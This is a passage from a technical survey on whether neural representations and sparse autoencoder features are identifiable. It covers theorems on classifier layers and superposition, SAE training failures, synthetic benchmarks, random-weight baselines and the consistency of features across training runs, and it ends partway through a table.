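
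Let m be the number of dimensions in the hidden layer, and let U be the matrix of the network's final weights. Their Theorem 4.1 says that if m ≥ n′, every network with the lowest possible loss satisfies

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W* and Uν(z) = 0

where A has rank n′. The proof first shows that a layer this wide can match the true probabilities exactly, and then uses the cancellation of denominators described above.

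The extra term ν(z) can be any function that the final weights ignore, including a highly nonlinear one. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, points out more generally that we can append any extra information to a representation and give it zero weight in the output, which changes the representation but no prediction. So predictions alone can never show that a network has discarded information. If m = n′, ν(z) must be zero, and h(z) is exactly Az.

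### One neuron for each factor

If there are as many neurons as factors, and the labels depend on every factor (m = n = n′), Theorem 4.3 gives conditions under which each neuron represents a single factor. The factors must be non-negative and, within each class, independent and exponentially distributed. Activations must also be non-negative. Among the networks with the lowest loss and a given amount of variance within classes, training must select the one with the smallest average squared activation, which Zhou and Klindt call its energy.

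Mixing costs energy. Take a neuron that computes az₁ + bz₂, where both factors have mean 1 within a class. Its variance there is a² + b², and its average squared activation is

2(a² + b²) + 2ab

Fixing the variance also fixes the first term. Since activations cannot be negative, neither a nor b can be negative, so the last term is smallest when one of them is zero. Two neurons that each represent one factor have a total energy of 4. If they instead compute 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ and 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂, the variance is the same but the energy rises to 5.92.

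Zhou and Klindt describe these factors as sparse, but an exponential variable is usually small and almost never exactly zero. Non-negativity seems to matter more. In simulations with five factors, their standard set-up gave an MCC of 0.994. Flipping the sign of 10% of the factor values lowered it to 0.770, while replacing the exponential distribution with a gamma distribution lowered it only to 0.990. A penalty on large weights was also important. Without it, only three of ten runs reached an MCC of 0.9 within a million training steps. With the strongest penalty they tried, all ten did.

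If single neurons capture single factors, two networks trained on similar data should have matching neurons. Zhou and Klindt tested this by automatically scoring how selectively each neuron responds and comparing that score with the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another system. More selective neurons had better matches in all 12 ordered pairs of four vision models. The relation was weaker among three small language models. They also compared two macaques, with 110 and 58 recorded neurons in a visual area. There, the correlations between selectivity and match quality were 0.158 and 0.135, and neither was statistically significant (p = 0.10 and 0.31).

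The results for vision models are consistent with the theorem, but also with other explanations. For example, both networks may have neurons that respond to some simple, common pattern, whether or not it is a latent factor. The test also covers only individual neurons, so it provides no evidence about recovering factors from superposition.

### More factors than dimensions

Theorem 4.4 covers the case in which n′ is smaller than n. The labels then depend on the factors only through a compressed measurement A*z with n′ entries:

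W* = U*A*

Suppose at most k factors are active at once, A* has spark greater than 2k, and m ≥ n′. Zhou and Klindt prove that the learned matrix A sends exactly the same vectors to zero as A* does. So A = BA* for some matrix B that loses no information, and A has the same spark as A*. By the argument for known dictionaries, each vector Az then has only one k-sparse code, the true z.

With the red, green and blue arrows, n is 3 and n′ is 2. If the labels depend only on the sum of the active arrows, a layer with two neurons learns three arrows in a plane, and any signal with one active colour has a unique 1-sparse code. In general, n′ dimensions allow at most n′/2 active factors, but the theorem does not limit the total number of factors.

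The theorem guarantees a unique code, but the matrix B can still make that code unstable. If B shrinks one direction of the plane to a tenth, the green and blue arrows can end up only 20 degrees apart instead of 120. The red arrow then points almost directly away from both, and the mutual coherence rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The spark is still 3, so the code remains unique, but a little noise is now enough to confuse green with blue. The loss does not penalize the shrinking, because the final weights can undo it.

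More importantly, finding z from Az requires knowing A. An analyst with a trained network sees only the activations and so must learn A as well. Theorem 4.4 does not solve this unknown-dictionary problem. Solving it still requires enough different combinations of active factors, as in the theorems of Hillar, Sommer and Garfinkle. If the layer has more than n′ dimensions, the analyst must first remove ν(z) by projecting the activations onto the directions that the final weights use. A sparse autoencoder trained on the raw activations would have to reconstruct ν(z) too.

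Zhou and Klindt ran a synthetic test with 16 factors, eight dimensions and 64 labels, with one, two or three factors active at a time. When they searched for sparse codes with the learned matrix A already known, they recovered the factors almost perfectly. Ordinary linear regression explained only about half of the variance, as expected with eight dimensions for 16 factors. When they had to learn the dictionary from the activations, the MCC was about 0.86 with one active factor and dropped markedly with more. The shortfall with one active factor probably comes from the algorithm, because this is the easiest case for identifiability and thousands of samples are plenty for 16 atoms.

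The encoder in this test was a matrix applied directly to the factors, so there was no nonlinear mixing to undo. The test therefore checks the sparse step of the theory but assumes the linear step.

### When the layer is too narrow

If m is smaller than n′, no network can match the label probabilities exactly, because the true scores vary in n′ directions and the network's scores vary in at most m. The best encoder is then generically nonlinear in the factors (Theorem 4.2).

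At the lowest possible loss, the average weight vector must be the same under the predicted and the true probabilities, for every z:

Σ q(y | z) u_y = Σ p(y | z) u_y, summing over the labels y

The best encoder with fewer than n′ dimensions cannot be linear. If it were, it would have to ignore some direction in z that affects the labels. Moving z in that direction would leave h, and therefore the left side, unchanged. But the true probabilities on the right would change, each in proportion to an exponential function with its own growth rate. Apart from special coincidences, their weighted average can stay constant only if all the vectors u_y are equal. The network would then give every label the same probability for every input, and even a simple linear encoder can do better.

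Zhou and Klindt tested this with n′ = 8 and layers of two to ten dimensions. When the layer had fewer than eight dimensions, a small nonlinear network matched the labels better than a linear encoder for all three factor distributions they tried. With eight or more, both matched the labels almost perfectly.

The theorem does not establish how nonlinear the best encoder is. If all the scores are small, the softmax function is nearly linear, and so is the encoder given by the equation above. The distortion should matter most when the network makes confident predictions. A sparse autoencoder might therefore work reasonably well on a layer that is slightly too narrow, but neither theorem guarantees this.

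### Two kinds of superposition

These results distinguish two ways a layer can represent more factors than it has dimensions. In the first, the labels depend on only a few combinations of many factors, and the network learns the same compression. In the second, the labels depend on every factor separately, and the layer is too narrow to give each one its own dimension.

Theorem 4.4 covers only inherited compression, a kind of superposition that widening the layer would not remove. This is because the part of the representation that affects the predictions has n′ dimensions however many neurons the layer has. For example, if the labels depend only on the sum of the coloured arrows, a layer of 100 neurons still represents three colours in a plane.

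The toy models of Elhage and colleagues are of the other kind, because a wider layer would have given each feature its own direction. They used a different loss, so Theorem 4.2 does not strictly apply, but the bottleneck is the same. Their encoder was also linear, so the network could not have developed the distortion that Zhou and Klindt predict.

The number of labels sometimes determines whether a network is wide enough for Theorem 4.1. The standard ImageNet dataset has 1,000 classes, so n′ is at most 999. The last hidden layer of the image classifier ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions, which is wide enough if the softmax model of the labels is right. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, so n′ could be far larger than the layer. Nobody knows the value of n′ for this model, because it depends on how the true probabilities of the next token vary with the unknown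 factors.

Zhou and Klindt's two theorems also leave open whether the best encoder is linear when sparse factors all matter separately to the output and the layer is too narrow to hold them. People usually have this kind of superposition in mind when they train a sparse autoencoder on a language model. Theorem 4.2 doesn't cover it because the theorem assumes that the factors can vary freely in every direction, at least within some region, and exactly sparse factors can't. With one active colour, for instance, the possible values of z lie on three lines. A linear encoder can ignore a direction that never occurs along any of them, so the proof no longer works.

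## Whether gradient descent finds the identifiable solution (2012 onward)

An identifiability theorem describes models that fit the data perfectly. Training produces a model that fits approximately, and that model can miss the true factors for four reasons. The loss may be lowest at a wrong solution. Gradient descent may stop before it reaches the lowest loss. There may be too little data to distinguish the right solution from others. And the encoder may be too simple to compute the right code, even with the right dictionary.

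The nonlinear theorems are the furthest from practice, because they assume an exact fit and a minimal count of nonzero entries. In practice, researchers replace this count with a penalty on absolute values or, like Moran and colleagues, with learned masks. Reizinger and colleagues point out that identifiability theory does not consider how a network is initialised. Linear dictionaries are simpler, and some algorithms for learning them have guarantees.

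### From provable algorithms to sparse autoencoders

Dictionary learning is NP-hard in general, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) notes, but typical cases can be much easier than the worst ones. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen et al., 2025) credits Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) with a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers both the dictionary and the codes when the codes are sparse.

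A square, invertible dictionary D shows how this is possible. Put many signals side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and their codes as the columns of Z, so that X = DZ. For any vector w,

wᵀX = (wᵀD)Z

which is a weighted sum of the rows of Z. Each row lists the strengths of one atom across all the signals, and most of its entries are zero. If each atom is active in 10% of the signals, independently of the others, a single row has 10% nonzero entries but a sum of two rows has 19%. We can therefore find the rows of Z by looking for the vectors w that make wᵀX as sparse as possible. If we replace the number of nonzero entries by the sum of absolute values, and exclude w = 0, linear programming can do the search.

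This method does not work for superposition. To pick out one row of Z, w must be perpendicular to every atom except one. When there are more atoms than dimensions, the other atoms usually span the whole space, so no such w exists.

In 2023, researchers who wanted to interpret language models turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). According to Korznikov et al., Bricken et al. and Huben et al. trained SAEs on small transformers and found latents that responded to recognisable things, such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. Other groups soon trained SAEs on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

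The researchers claimed that SAEs split activations into features with a single meaning each. They assumed that a network trained to reconstruct activations from a sparse code will learn atoms that match the directions the language model uses. They had no proof of this, and their evidence came mostly from reading the inputs that activated each latent.

### When the loss is lowest at the wrong dictionary

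Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the best possible SAE recovers the true factors. In their model, the factors are independent and non-negative, each is zero with probability S, and the activation is h = Dz. Their SAE uses the same matrix W in its encoder and decoder, without offsets or a penalty on the code:

ẑ = σ(Wh),  ĥ = Wᵀẑ

They prove that as S approaches one, W = Dᵀ has the lowest possible loss and recovers every factor, if no two atoms have a positive dot product. When S is close to one, almost every activation contains at most one active factor, which the SAE recovers exactly, as in the earlier example of the red, green and blue arrows.

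This solution can fail when several factors are active. In one of their examples, the first factor has its own dimension, while the second and third point in opposite directions along another. If the true code is (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), the SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0), so the second factor, which was the strongest, appears weaker than the first. In another example, with three evenly spaced arrows, the true code (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) becomes (0.3, 0, 0).

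The SAE is only partly responsible for these errors. In the first example, the true code (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) and the SAE's sparser code (0.5, 0.2, 0) produce exactly the same activation, so no method could recover the true code from that activation alone. In the second example, the true code is again unidentifiable because (0.4, 0.2, 0) fits the activation just as well, but the SAE also makes its own error, since its code doesn't reproduce the activation.

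Cui and colleagues also compare the error in the reconstruction with the error in the code. If r = z − ẑ, then at W = Dᵀ

‖h − ĥ‖² − ‖z − ẑ‖² = rᵀ(DᵀD − I)r

The right side is zero for every r only if the atoms are perpendicular, which is impossible when there are more atoms than dimensions. Some errors in the code then don't change the reconstruction, because D maps them to zero. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight to the dimensions of h that mix the most features, and report that this makes the learned features easier to interpret.

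Their positive result covers only dictionaries with at most two features per dimension, because at most 2n vectors in n dimensions can avoid having any positive dot product with one another. SAEs commonly have 16 to 64 atoms per dimension.

Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique when the SAE has as many units as there are factors. With ReLU, uniqueness needs a further condition. Suppose four features point up, down, left and right in a plane, and only one is active at a time. An SAE whose four units point along the diagonals reconstructs "up" as 0.71 of up-left plus 0.71 of up-right, and reconstructs the other three features likewise. This SAE has zero loss although none of its units points along a true feature.

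An ℓ₁ penalty on the code would solve this problem, because the diagonal code for "up" has a total strength of 1.41, while the true code has a total of 1. But the same penalty can also give a false dictionary a lower loss than the true one. Suppose perpendicular atoms a and b stand for "dog" and "spaniel", each with strength one, so that every text about a spaniel contains a + b. The true code for such a text has a total strength of 2. If we replace b with the atom (a + b)/√2, that atom alone can code the text at a strength of 1.41. Texts about other dogs still use a. Both dictionaries reconstruct everything perfectly, so the false one has the lower loss under any ℓ₁ penalty, however small. Its "dog" latent is then inactive for spaniels, an error that researchers call feature absorption.

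Even if the dictionary is correct, the penalty shrinks the estimated strengths. For a single active atom of strength z, the SAE minimises (z − ẑ)² + λẑ, so it returns z − λ/2. TopK avoids this bias because it has no penalty, but an analyst must choose k.

The loss can also be lowest for mixed atoms when the SAE is too small. Suppose the "spaniel" feature b appears in half the texts that contain a, and the SAE has only one latent for both. The atom that minimises the squared error points along a + 0.62b, which matches neither feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, assume that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. Garfinkle and Hillar's dictionary theorem doesn't cover this case, since it allows the learned dictionary to have too many atoms but not too few.

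### Where gradient descent can stop

Even when the correct dictionary has the lowest loss, training may not reach it. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for SAEs and two related methods: transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, and crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers at once.

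They simplify the loss by considering inputs that contain a single feature. For an SAE it becomes

L̃ = Σᵢ Mᵢ ‖dᵢ − D̂σ(Wₑdᵢ)‖²

where dᵢ is a true atom, D̂ is the learned dictionary, and Mᵢ is larger for features that often occur alone and strongly. The simplified loss is zero whenever the SAE reproduces each true atom, whatever code it uses to do so. The diagonal SAE above does this. Tang and colleagues show a similar case with four known features, in which an SAE reached almost zero loss although none of its directions matched a true one.

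The simplification is accurate only for extremely sparse codes. Tang and colleagues bound the difference between L̃ and the real loss by q²C, where q is the average number of features active at once and C is the largest squared error on any input. The bound applies for q up to 1, but at q = 1 it is no smaller than the largest possible loss, so it is informative only when most inputs contain no features.

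For a fixed pattern of which features activate which neurons, L̃ is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when we hold the other constant. A point where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower L̃ is called a partial minimum, and it is not necessarily the best solution.

The smallest example in the paper has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two neurons. Only the more active neuron contributes to the output. Neuron 1 has encoder weights (1, 1) and the atom (½, ½). All of neuron 2's weights are zero. Either feature gives neuron 1 an activation of 1, so the SAE returns (½, ½) in both cases. The squared error is ½ for each feature, so the total loss is 1. The correct solution gives each feature its own neuron and has zero loss.

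Changing only neuron 1's decoder cannot lower the loss, because its current value, (½, ½), is already the average of the two features it has to reproduce. Changing only its encoder does not help either, because the activation for each feature is already at its best value, 1. Changing both together also fails, because as long as neuron 1 handles both features alone, the SAE multiplies its input by a rank-one matrix, and no such matrix brings the loss below 1. Neuron 2 never fires, so it receives no gradient, and training can lower the loss only if something revives it.

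Tang and colleagues prove that partial minima with a positive loss are common. One exists for every division of features among neurons that some encoder can produce and that gives at least one neuron several features. When there are at least as many neurons as features, such a division must also leave at least one neuron with no features. This helps explain why practitioners reset neurons that have stopped firing. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, an SAE with 131,072 latents reached a lower loss when the researchers reset its dead neurons.

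But the theorem establishes only that these points exist, not how often training ends at one. Some may be saddle points, which gradient descent can escape by changing the encoder and decoder together. The Llama test measured the loss, which may not show whether the atoms became more accurate. Reizinger and colleagues cite evidence that, when the loss is already close to its optimum, models with slightly different losses can be qualitatively different.

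Tang and colleagues propose a remedy called feature anchoring. It adds a penalty that keeps some of the SAE's encoder and decoder directions close to features the analyst already knows, and leaves the other directions free. They tested it on artificial data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, using SAEs with 16,000 latents. A feature counted as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it, and the score excluded the anchored features. Anchoring raised recovery from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK, and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK, a variant that keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs instead of a fixed number for each input. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, whose units fire only above a threshold, recovered no features by this standard, with or without anchors.

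These gains are small, and the data have only 1.3 features per dimension. About ten features are active in each input, far too many for the simplified loss to be a reliable guide. The effect was larger on image embeddings, where 30 anchors raised a TopK SAE's score from zero to 24%. However, the researchers did not know the true features of these embeddings, so they used the average embedding of each image class instead. Class averages may resemble one another because all the embeddings have something in common, and anchoring to some would then raise the score for others too.

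### A training rule with a recovery guarantee

Chen and colleagues designed an SAE training rule and proved that it recovers the unknown features, assuming that each activation is a sparse, non-negative sum of them. They allow more features than dimensions. For example, a language model processing a text about a muddy footprint and a broken window might add the two corresponding features before predicting the word "burglary".

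In their SAE, neuron m computes σ(w_m · h + b_m). The training rule, bias adaptation, adjusts the offset b_m to control how often the neuron fires. If the neuron fires too often, a lower offset restricts it to the inputs that match its weights best, and if it never fires, a higher offset makes it start firing.

A rough argument shows why this could help. Suppose a neuron's random starting weights are slightly closer to one feature than to the others. With a low offset, the neuron fires mainly on inputs that contain this feature. Training then moves its weights towards those inputs, which makes their shared feature more prominent in the weights. In a wide network, each feature is likely to have at least one neuron that starts closer to it than to any other feature.

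Chen and colleagues prove that bias adaptation recovers all the features if the data come from their statistical model and meet further conditions. They believe this is the first such guarantee for an SAE training algorithm. The proof covers a simplified version of the method, not Group Bias Adaptation, the improved version they applied to language models. They report that, on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, Group Bias Adaptation matched the best existing trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and gave more consistent results across runs than TopK. These results are encouraging, but nobody knows whether the activations of these models satisfy the theorem's conditions.

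### What a one-pass encoder can compute

An SAE encodes every signal with the same simple formula instead of solving a separate problem for each, and the accuracy it loses by doing so is called the amortisation gap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025) on the theoretical limits of such encoders.

The gap can appear even when the dictionary is known and every code is unique. For example, five unit-length atoms placed as far apart as possible in four dimensions have pairwise dot products of −¼ and sum to zero. Any four of them are linearly independent, so the spark is five, and every code with two active atoms is unique.

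An encoder unit for the first atom, d₁, should output that atom's strength. When the unit fires, its output is w · h + b, as with ReLU or TopK. To be correct whenever d₁ appears alone, at any strength, it needs w · d₁ = 1 and b = 0. To stay correct when a second atom is also active, it needs w · dⱼ = 0 for each of the other four atoms, so w must be perpendicular to all the atoms but one, as in the search for sparse rows. But d₁ is minus the sum of the other four, so w · d₁ would also have to be 0, and no choice of weights works.

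If the encoder uses the atoms as its weights, it reads two atoms that are both active with strength 1 as 0.75 each. If their strengths are 1 and 0.2, the readings are 0.95 and −0.05, and ReLU removes the weaker one. The readings still rank the atoms in the right order, so in this example we could choose the two highest and compute their exact strengths by least squares. With many atoms per dimension, the ranking can also be wrong.

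Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested SAEs with a more powerful encoder, matching pursuit, which chooses one atom, subtracts its contribution from the activation, and then chooses the next. On artificial data, these SAEs reconstructed the activations best but did poorly at recovering the features. Packing the same number of features into fewer dimensions improved reconstruction further but made recovery worse. They conclude that the more flexible encoder was fitting accidental overlaps between features. A simple encoder may therefore keep an SAE from learning some false dictionaries, although it cannot compute the exact codes.

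### Tests with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of SAE on artificial activations with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. They chose each feature's direction at random, and on average 20 features were active at once. They set the SAEs to match the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. A feature counted as recovered if some atom had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

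When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200. The JumpReLU SAE and the Matryoshka SAE, which also trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the large one, recovered almost none. These last three SAEs still explained about two-thirds of the variance in the activations, which many researchers would consider a reasonably good reconstruction.

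In a more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three each recovered 7–9%, though all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the features they found were among the most common.

A random dictionary in 100 dimensions has a spark of 101, so codes with up to 50 active atoms are unique when the dictionary is known. The codes in this set-up are therefore identifiable, but only from an exact fit, and the SAEs left about a third of the variance unexplained. The coherence condition, which would guarantee that practical methods find the codes, allows at most five active atoms even for the best possible dictionary of this size.

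Even with the true atoms as its weights, the encoder would also have great difficulty telling active features from inactive ones. Each reading would contain interference from about 20 other features, with a standard deviation of roughly half the strength of a typical active feature. By this estimate, which is not from the paper, more than 50 of the 3,180 inactive features would give stronger readings than a typical active one on a typical input. The true dictionary might therefore not give a one-pass encoder its lowest possible loss.

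The success of TopK shows that training can find the right atoms despite this interference. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. BatchTopK failed even though its more flexible rule, which requires only an average of 20 active latents, allows for the variation in the number of active features between inputs in this data set. The comparison does not establish whether it failed because the false solution had a lower loss or because gradient descent never reached the true one.

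It is also unclear how far the result generalises. BatchTopK's recovery collapsed with 32 features per dimension, but it did about as well as TopK on the data of Tang and colleagues, which had far fewer features per dimension and many more latents than features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to make such tests larger and more realistic. Its standard data set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which 34 features are active at once on average. Some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them belong to hierarchies in which, for example, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the data set has features.

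No SAE recovered the features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it and computed its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. Matryoshka SAEs did best, reaching about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained with the correct labels for the 4,096 most common features, reached 0.974.

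Logistic regression detects a feature by comparing a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, much as an SAE's encoder does. Its high score therefore suggests that a one-pass encoder can detect most of these common features, and that the SAEs failed to learn the right weights without labels. Interference is less of a problem in this data set, at about a fifth to a quarter of a feature's typical strength. The SAEs probably also had enough data, since they trained on 200 million samples, in which even the rarest features should each appear about 100,000 times.

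More data would not remove the disadvantage of rare features. In Korznikov and colleagues' test with uneven feature frequencies, the most common features occur about 20,000 times as often as the rarest, so an SAE that misses one of the most common adds about 20,000 times as much to its average loss as one that misses one of the rarest. A larger data set gives a better estimate of the loss but doesn't change this ratio.

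The two groups disagree about which SAE recovers features best. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAEs on SynthSAEBench and measured the average cosine between each true feature and its closest atom. With 20 active latents, TopK scored 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features better than BatchTopK or JumpReLU, but their main comparison did not include plain TopK. Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring, because Korznikov and colleagues match every true feature to its closest atom, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair atoms and features one to one and do not count features without a partner. Results on artificial data do not yet show clearly which SAE to trust on a language model.

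### SAEs with random weights

The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers judge its SAEs by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether a good score shows that an SAE has learned anything. They trained ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, with 32 latents per dimension and 500 million tokens of text. They then compared these with SAEs whose weights were partly random:

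- A frozen decoder has random atoms that never change, while the encoder learns as usual.
- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each atom must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- A frozen encoder has random weights, and only its thresholds and the decoder learn.

Each SAE received three scores. The first measured how well it reconstructed the activations. The second measured how well a single latent could predict a property of a text, such as its topic, where guessing scores 0.5. The third, for causal editing, measured whether changing the latents could change one fact without changing others. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an average of 160 active latents.

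| SAE | Explained variance | Prediction from one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also asked one language model to describe what activates a latent, then tested whether another could use the description to predict when the latent would fire. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the one with a soft-frozen decoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 70%.

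Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the partly random SAEs match the trained ones, so these scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. "Match" is too strong, because no single random version equals the trained SAE on all the scores, and the headline comparison uses the best random version for each score. In their statistical tests across both models, with three runs per version, the trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at prediction in 21 of 30 and at causal editing in 20 of 30. On layer 19 of Gemma, the trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.81 for prediction and the best random version scored 0.74. Guessing scores 0.5, so training accounts for about a quarter of the trained SAE's improvement over chance in this case.

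Causal editing scores are particularly hard to interpret because an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. The score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone, and such an edit fails completely on the first and succeeds completely on the second. One JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder on Llama explained none of the variance and predicted no better than chance, but still scored 0.485. The fully trained version scored only 0.527. The scores on Llama and on layer 19 of Gemma are similar mainly because no SAE, trained or random, did much better than an edit with no effect.

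The random versions are also only partly random. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, and only this matters for predicting properties of a text. The frozen atoms in the table also come from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. A soft-frozen atom has even more freedom because it can combine 0.8 of its starting direction with 0.6 of any perpendicular direction. This gives it a cosine of 0.6 with a feature it has learned, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

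Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has almost no chance of lying within the permitted distance of a given feature. The calculation is correct, but it rules out only close alignment. Even the tighter limit of 0.95 that they tested allows a cosine of 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to the starting direction. Under that limit, the causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the prediction score from 0.66 to 0.64.

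The frozen encoder is the clearest test of whether latents fire in meaningful patterns, because its weights stay random throughout training. It scored clearly lower than the trained SAE on prediction and interpretability, but some of its latents still had clear descriptions, such as words for kindness and other positive traits. Finding a few convincing latents in a dictionary of 73,728 is therefore weak evidence that training discovered them.

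To explain the strong results of the soft-frozen decoder, Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary SAEs may undergo "lazy training", in which a network lowers its loss by slightly adjusting its random starting weights and learns few new directions. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most atoms were still close to their starting directions. But by 10% of training, most atoms had already moved to a cosine of about 0.8 with their starting directions. These measurements cover only the start of training, so they do not show the atoms' final directions.

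Korznikov and colleagues also repeated the experiment with TopK, the SAE that had done so well on artificial data. On Gemma, its partly random versions again scored close to the trained one, and they infer that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the simple artificial data. Their own argument undermines this inference, because if these scores cannot show whether an SAE has recovered the true features, they are not evidence that TopK failed to recover them in Gemma.

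## Whether repeated training of a sparse autoencoder gives the same features (2023 onward)

Nobody can compare an SAE's atoms with a language model's true features, but researchers can easily train the same SAE twice and compare the results. If SAEs are statistically identifiable, two runs on the same activations should give the same atoms and the same codes, apart from their order. In practice, the runs share only some of their atoms, and published estimates of the overlap vary widely.

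### Matching atoms between runs

An SAE's latents have no natural order, so the first latent in one run may correspond to the nine-hundredth in another. Researchers therefore pair the atoms one to one, as they do when computing an MCC, but compare them by cosine similarity instead of correlation. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing. A quicker approach matches each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other run, even if several atoms share a neighbour. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the two approaches gave almost identical sets of matched atoms.

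After matching the atoms of two dictionaries, some researchers report the average cosine similarity of the matched pairs, and others report the share of atoms whose cosine similarity with their match is above a threshold, often 0.7. Chance has little effect on either measure in a layer of normal size. By a rough estimate, two random dictionaries of 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions would have an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 after matching.

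### Low and high estimates

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. They then matched latents across the two SAEs twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder atoms, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

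They also trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. About 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Latents without a counterpart were harder to explain on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest available match in another run had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

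Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) were more hopeful in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They argue that researchers should aim for agreement between runs and routinely report it, because otherwise they must interpret each new SAE from scratch and cannot replicate findings about particular features. Their score, PW-MCC, is the average absolute cosine between atoms matched one-to-one across runs. It was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on another layer of Pythia-160M. Similar atoms also tended to have similar meanings. When a language model rated how closely the descriptions of two paired latents agreed, pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

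Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why TopK runs should agree. Suppose the encoder exactly recovers every k-sparse code from the signal built from it. Then no two k-sparse codes can give the same signal, so the spark of the dictionary is greater than 2k. With perfect reconstruction and enough samples, the dictionary is unique by Hillar and Sommer's theorem. But an ordinary one-pass encoder cannot recover every k-sparse code if k is at least two and there are more atoms than dimensions, as in the earlier example of five atoms in four dimensions. The proof therefore does not apply to such an encoder, though the dictionary may still be unique.

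### Why the estimates differ

An average cosine of 0.80 and a share of 42% are not directly comparable. An average of 0.80 implies only that at least a third of the pairs have cosines of 0.7 or more. The actual share of such pairs was probably much higher than a third, because 83% of the pairs that Song and colleagues studied had cosines above 0.58. So the two groups seem to have found different levels of agreement, as well as measuring agreement differently.

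One reason is that Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match. Their dictionary was also twice as large, and they found that agreement falls as the dictionary grows or as more latents are active at once. Song and colleagues tried several training settings and selected the one with the highest agreement, so 0.80 is a best case. Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens, which should have raised their agreement, since they found that longer training increases it.

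Agreement is also higher for features that occur more often. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, the rarest group of latents had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, and the most common group had 0.96. One would expect this if rare features contribute little to the loss. An average over all latents therefore depends on how many rare ones the dictionary contains.

The effect of architecture is less clear. Song and colleagues found the highest agreement with TopK and BatchTopK, but Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an ℓ₁ penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues support Paulo and Belrose on this point. They call a latent stable if a similar atom, with a cosine of at least 0.7, appears in at least 95% of other runs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5%. These are their results for three kinds of SAE with 16,384 latents and similar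 sparsity:

| SAE | Average active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with ℓ₁ penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
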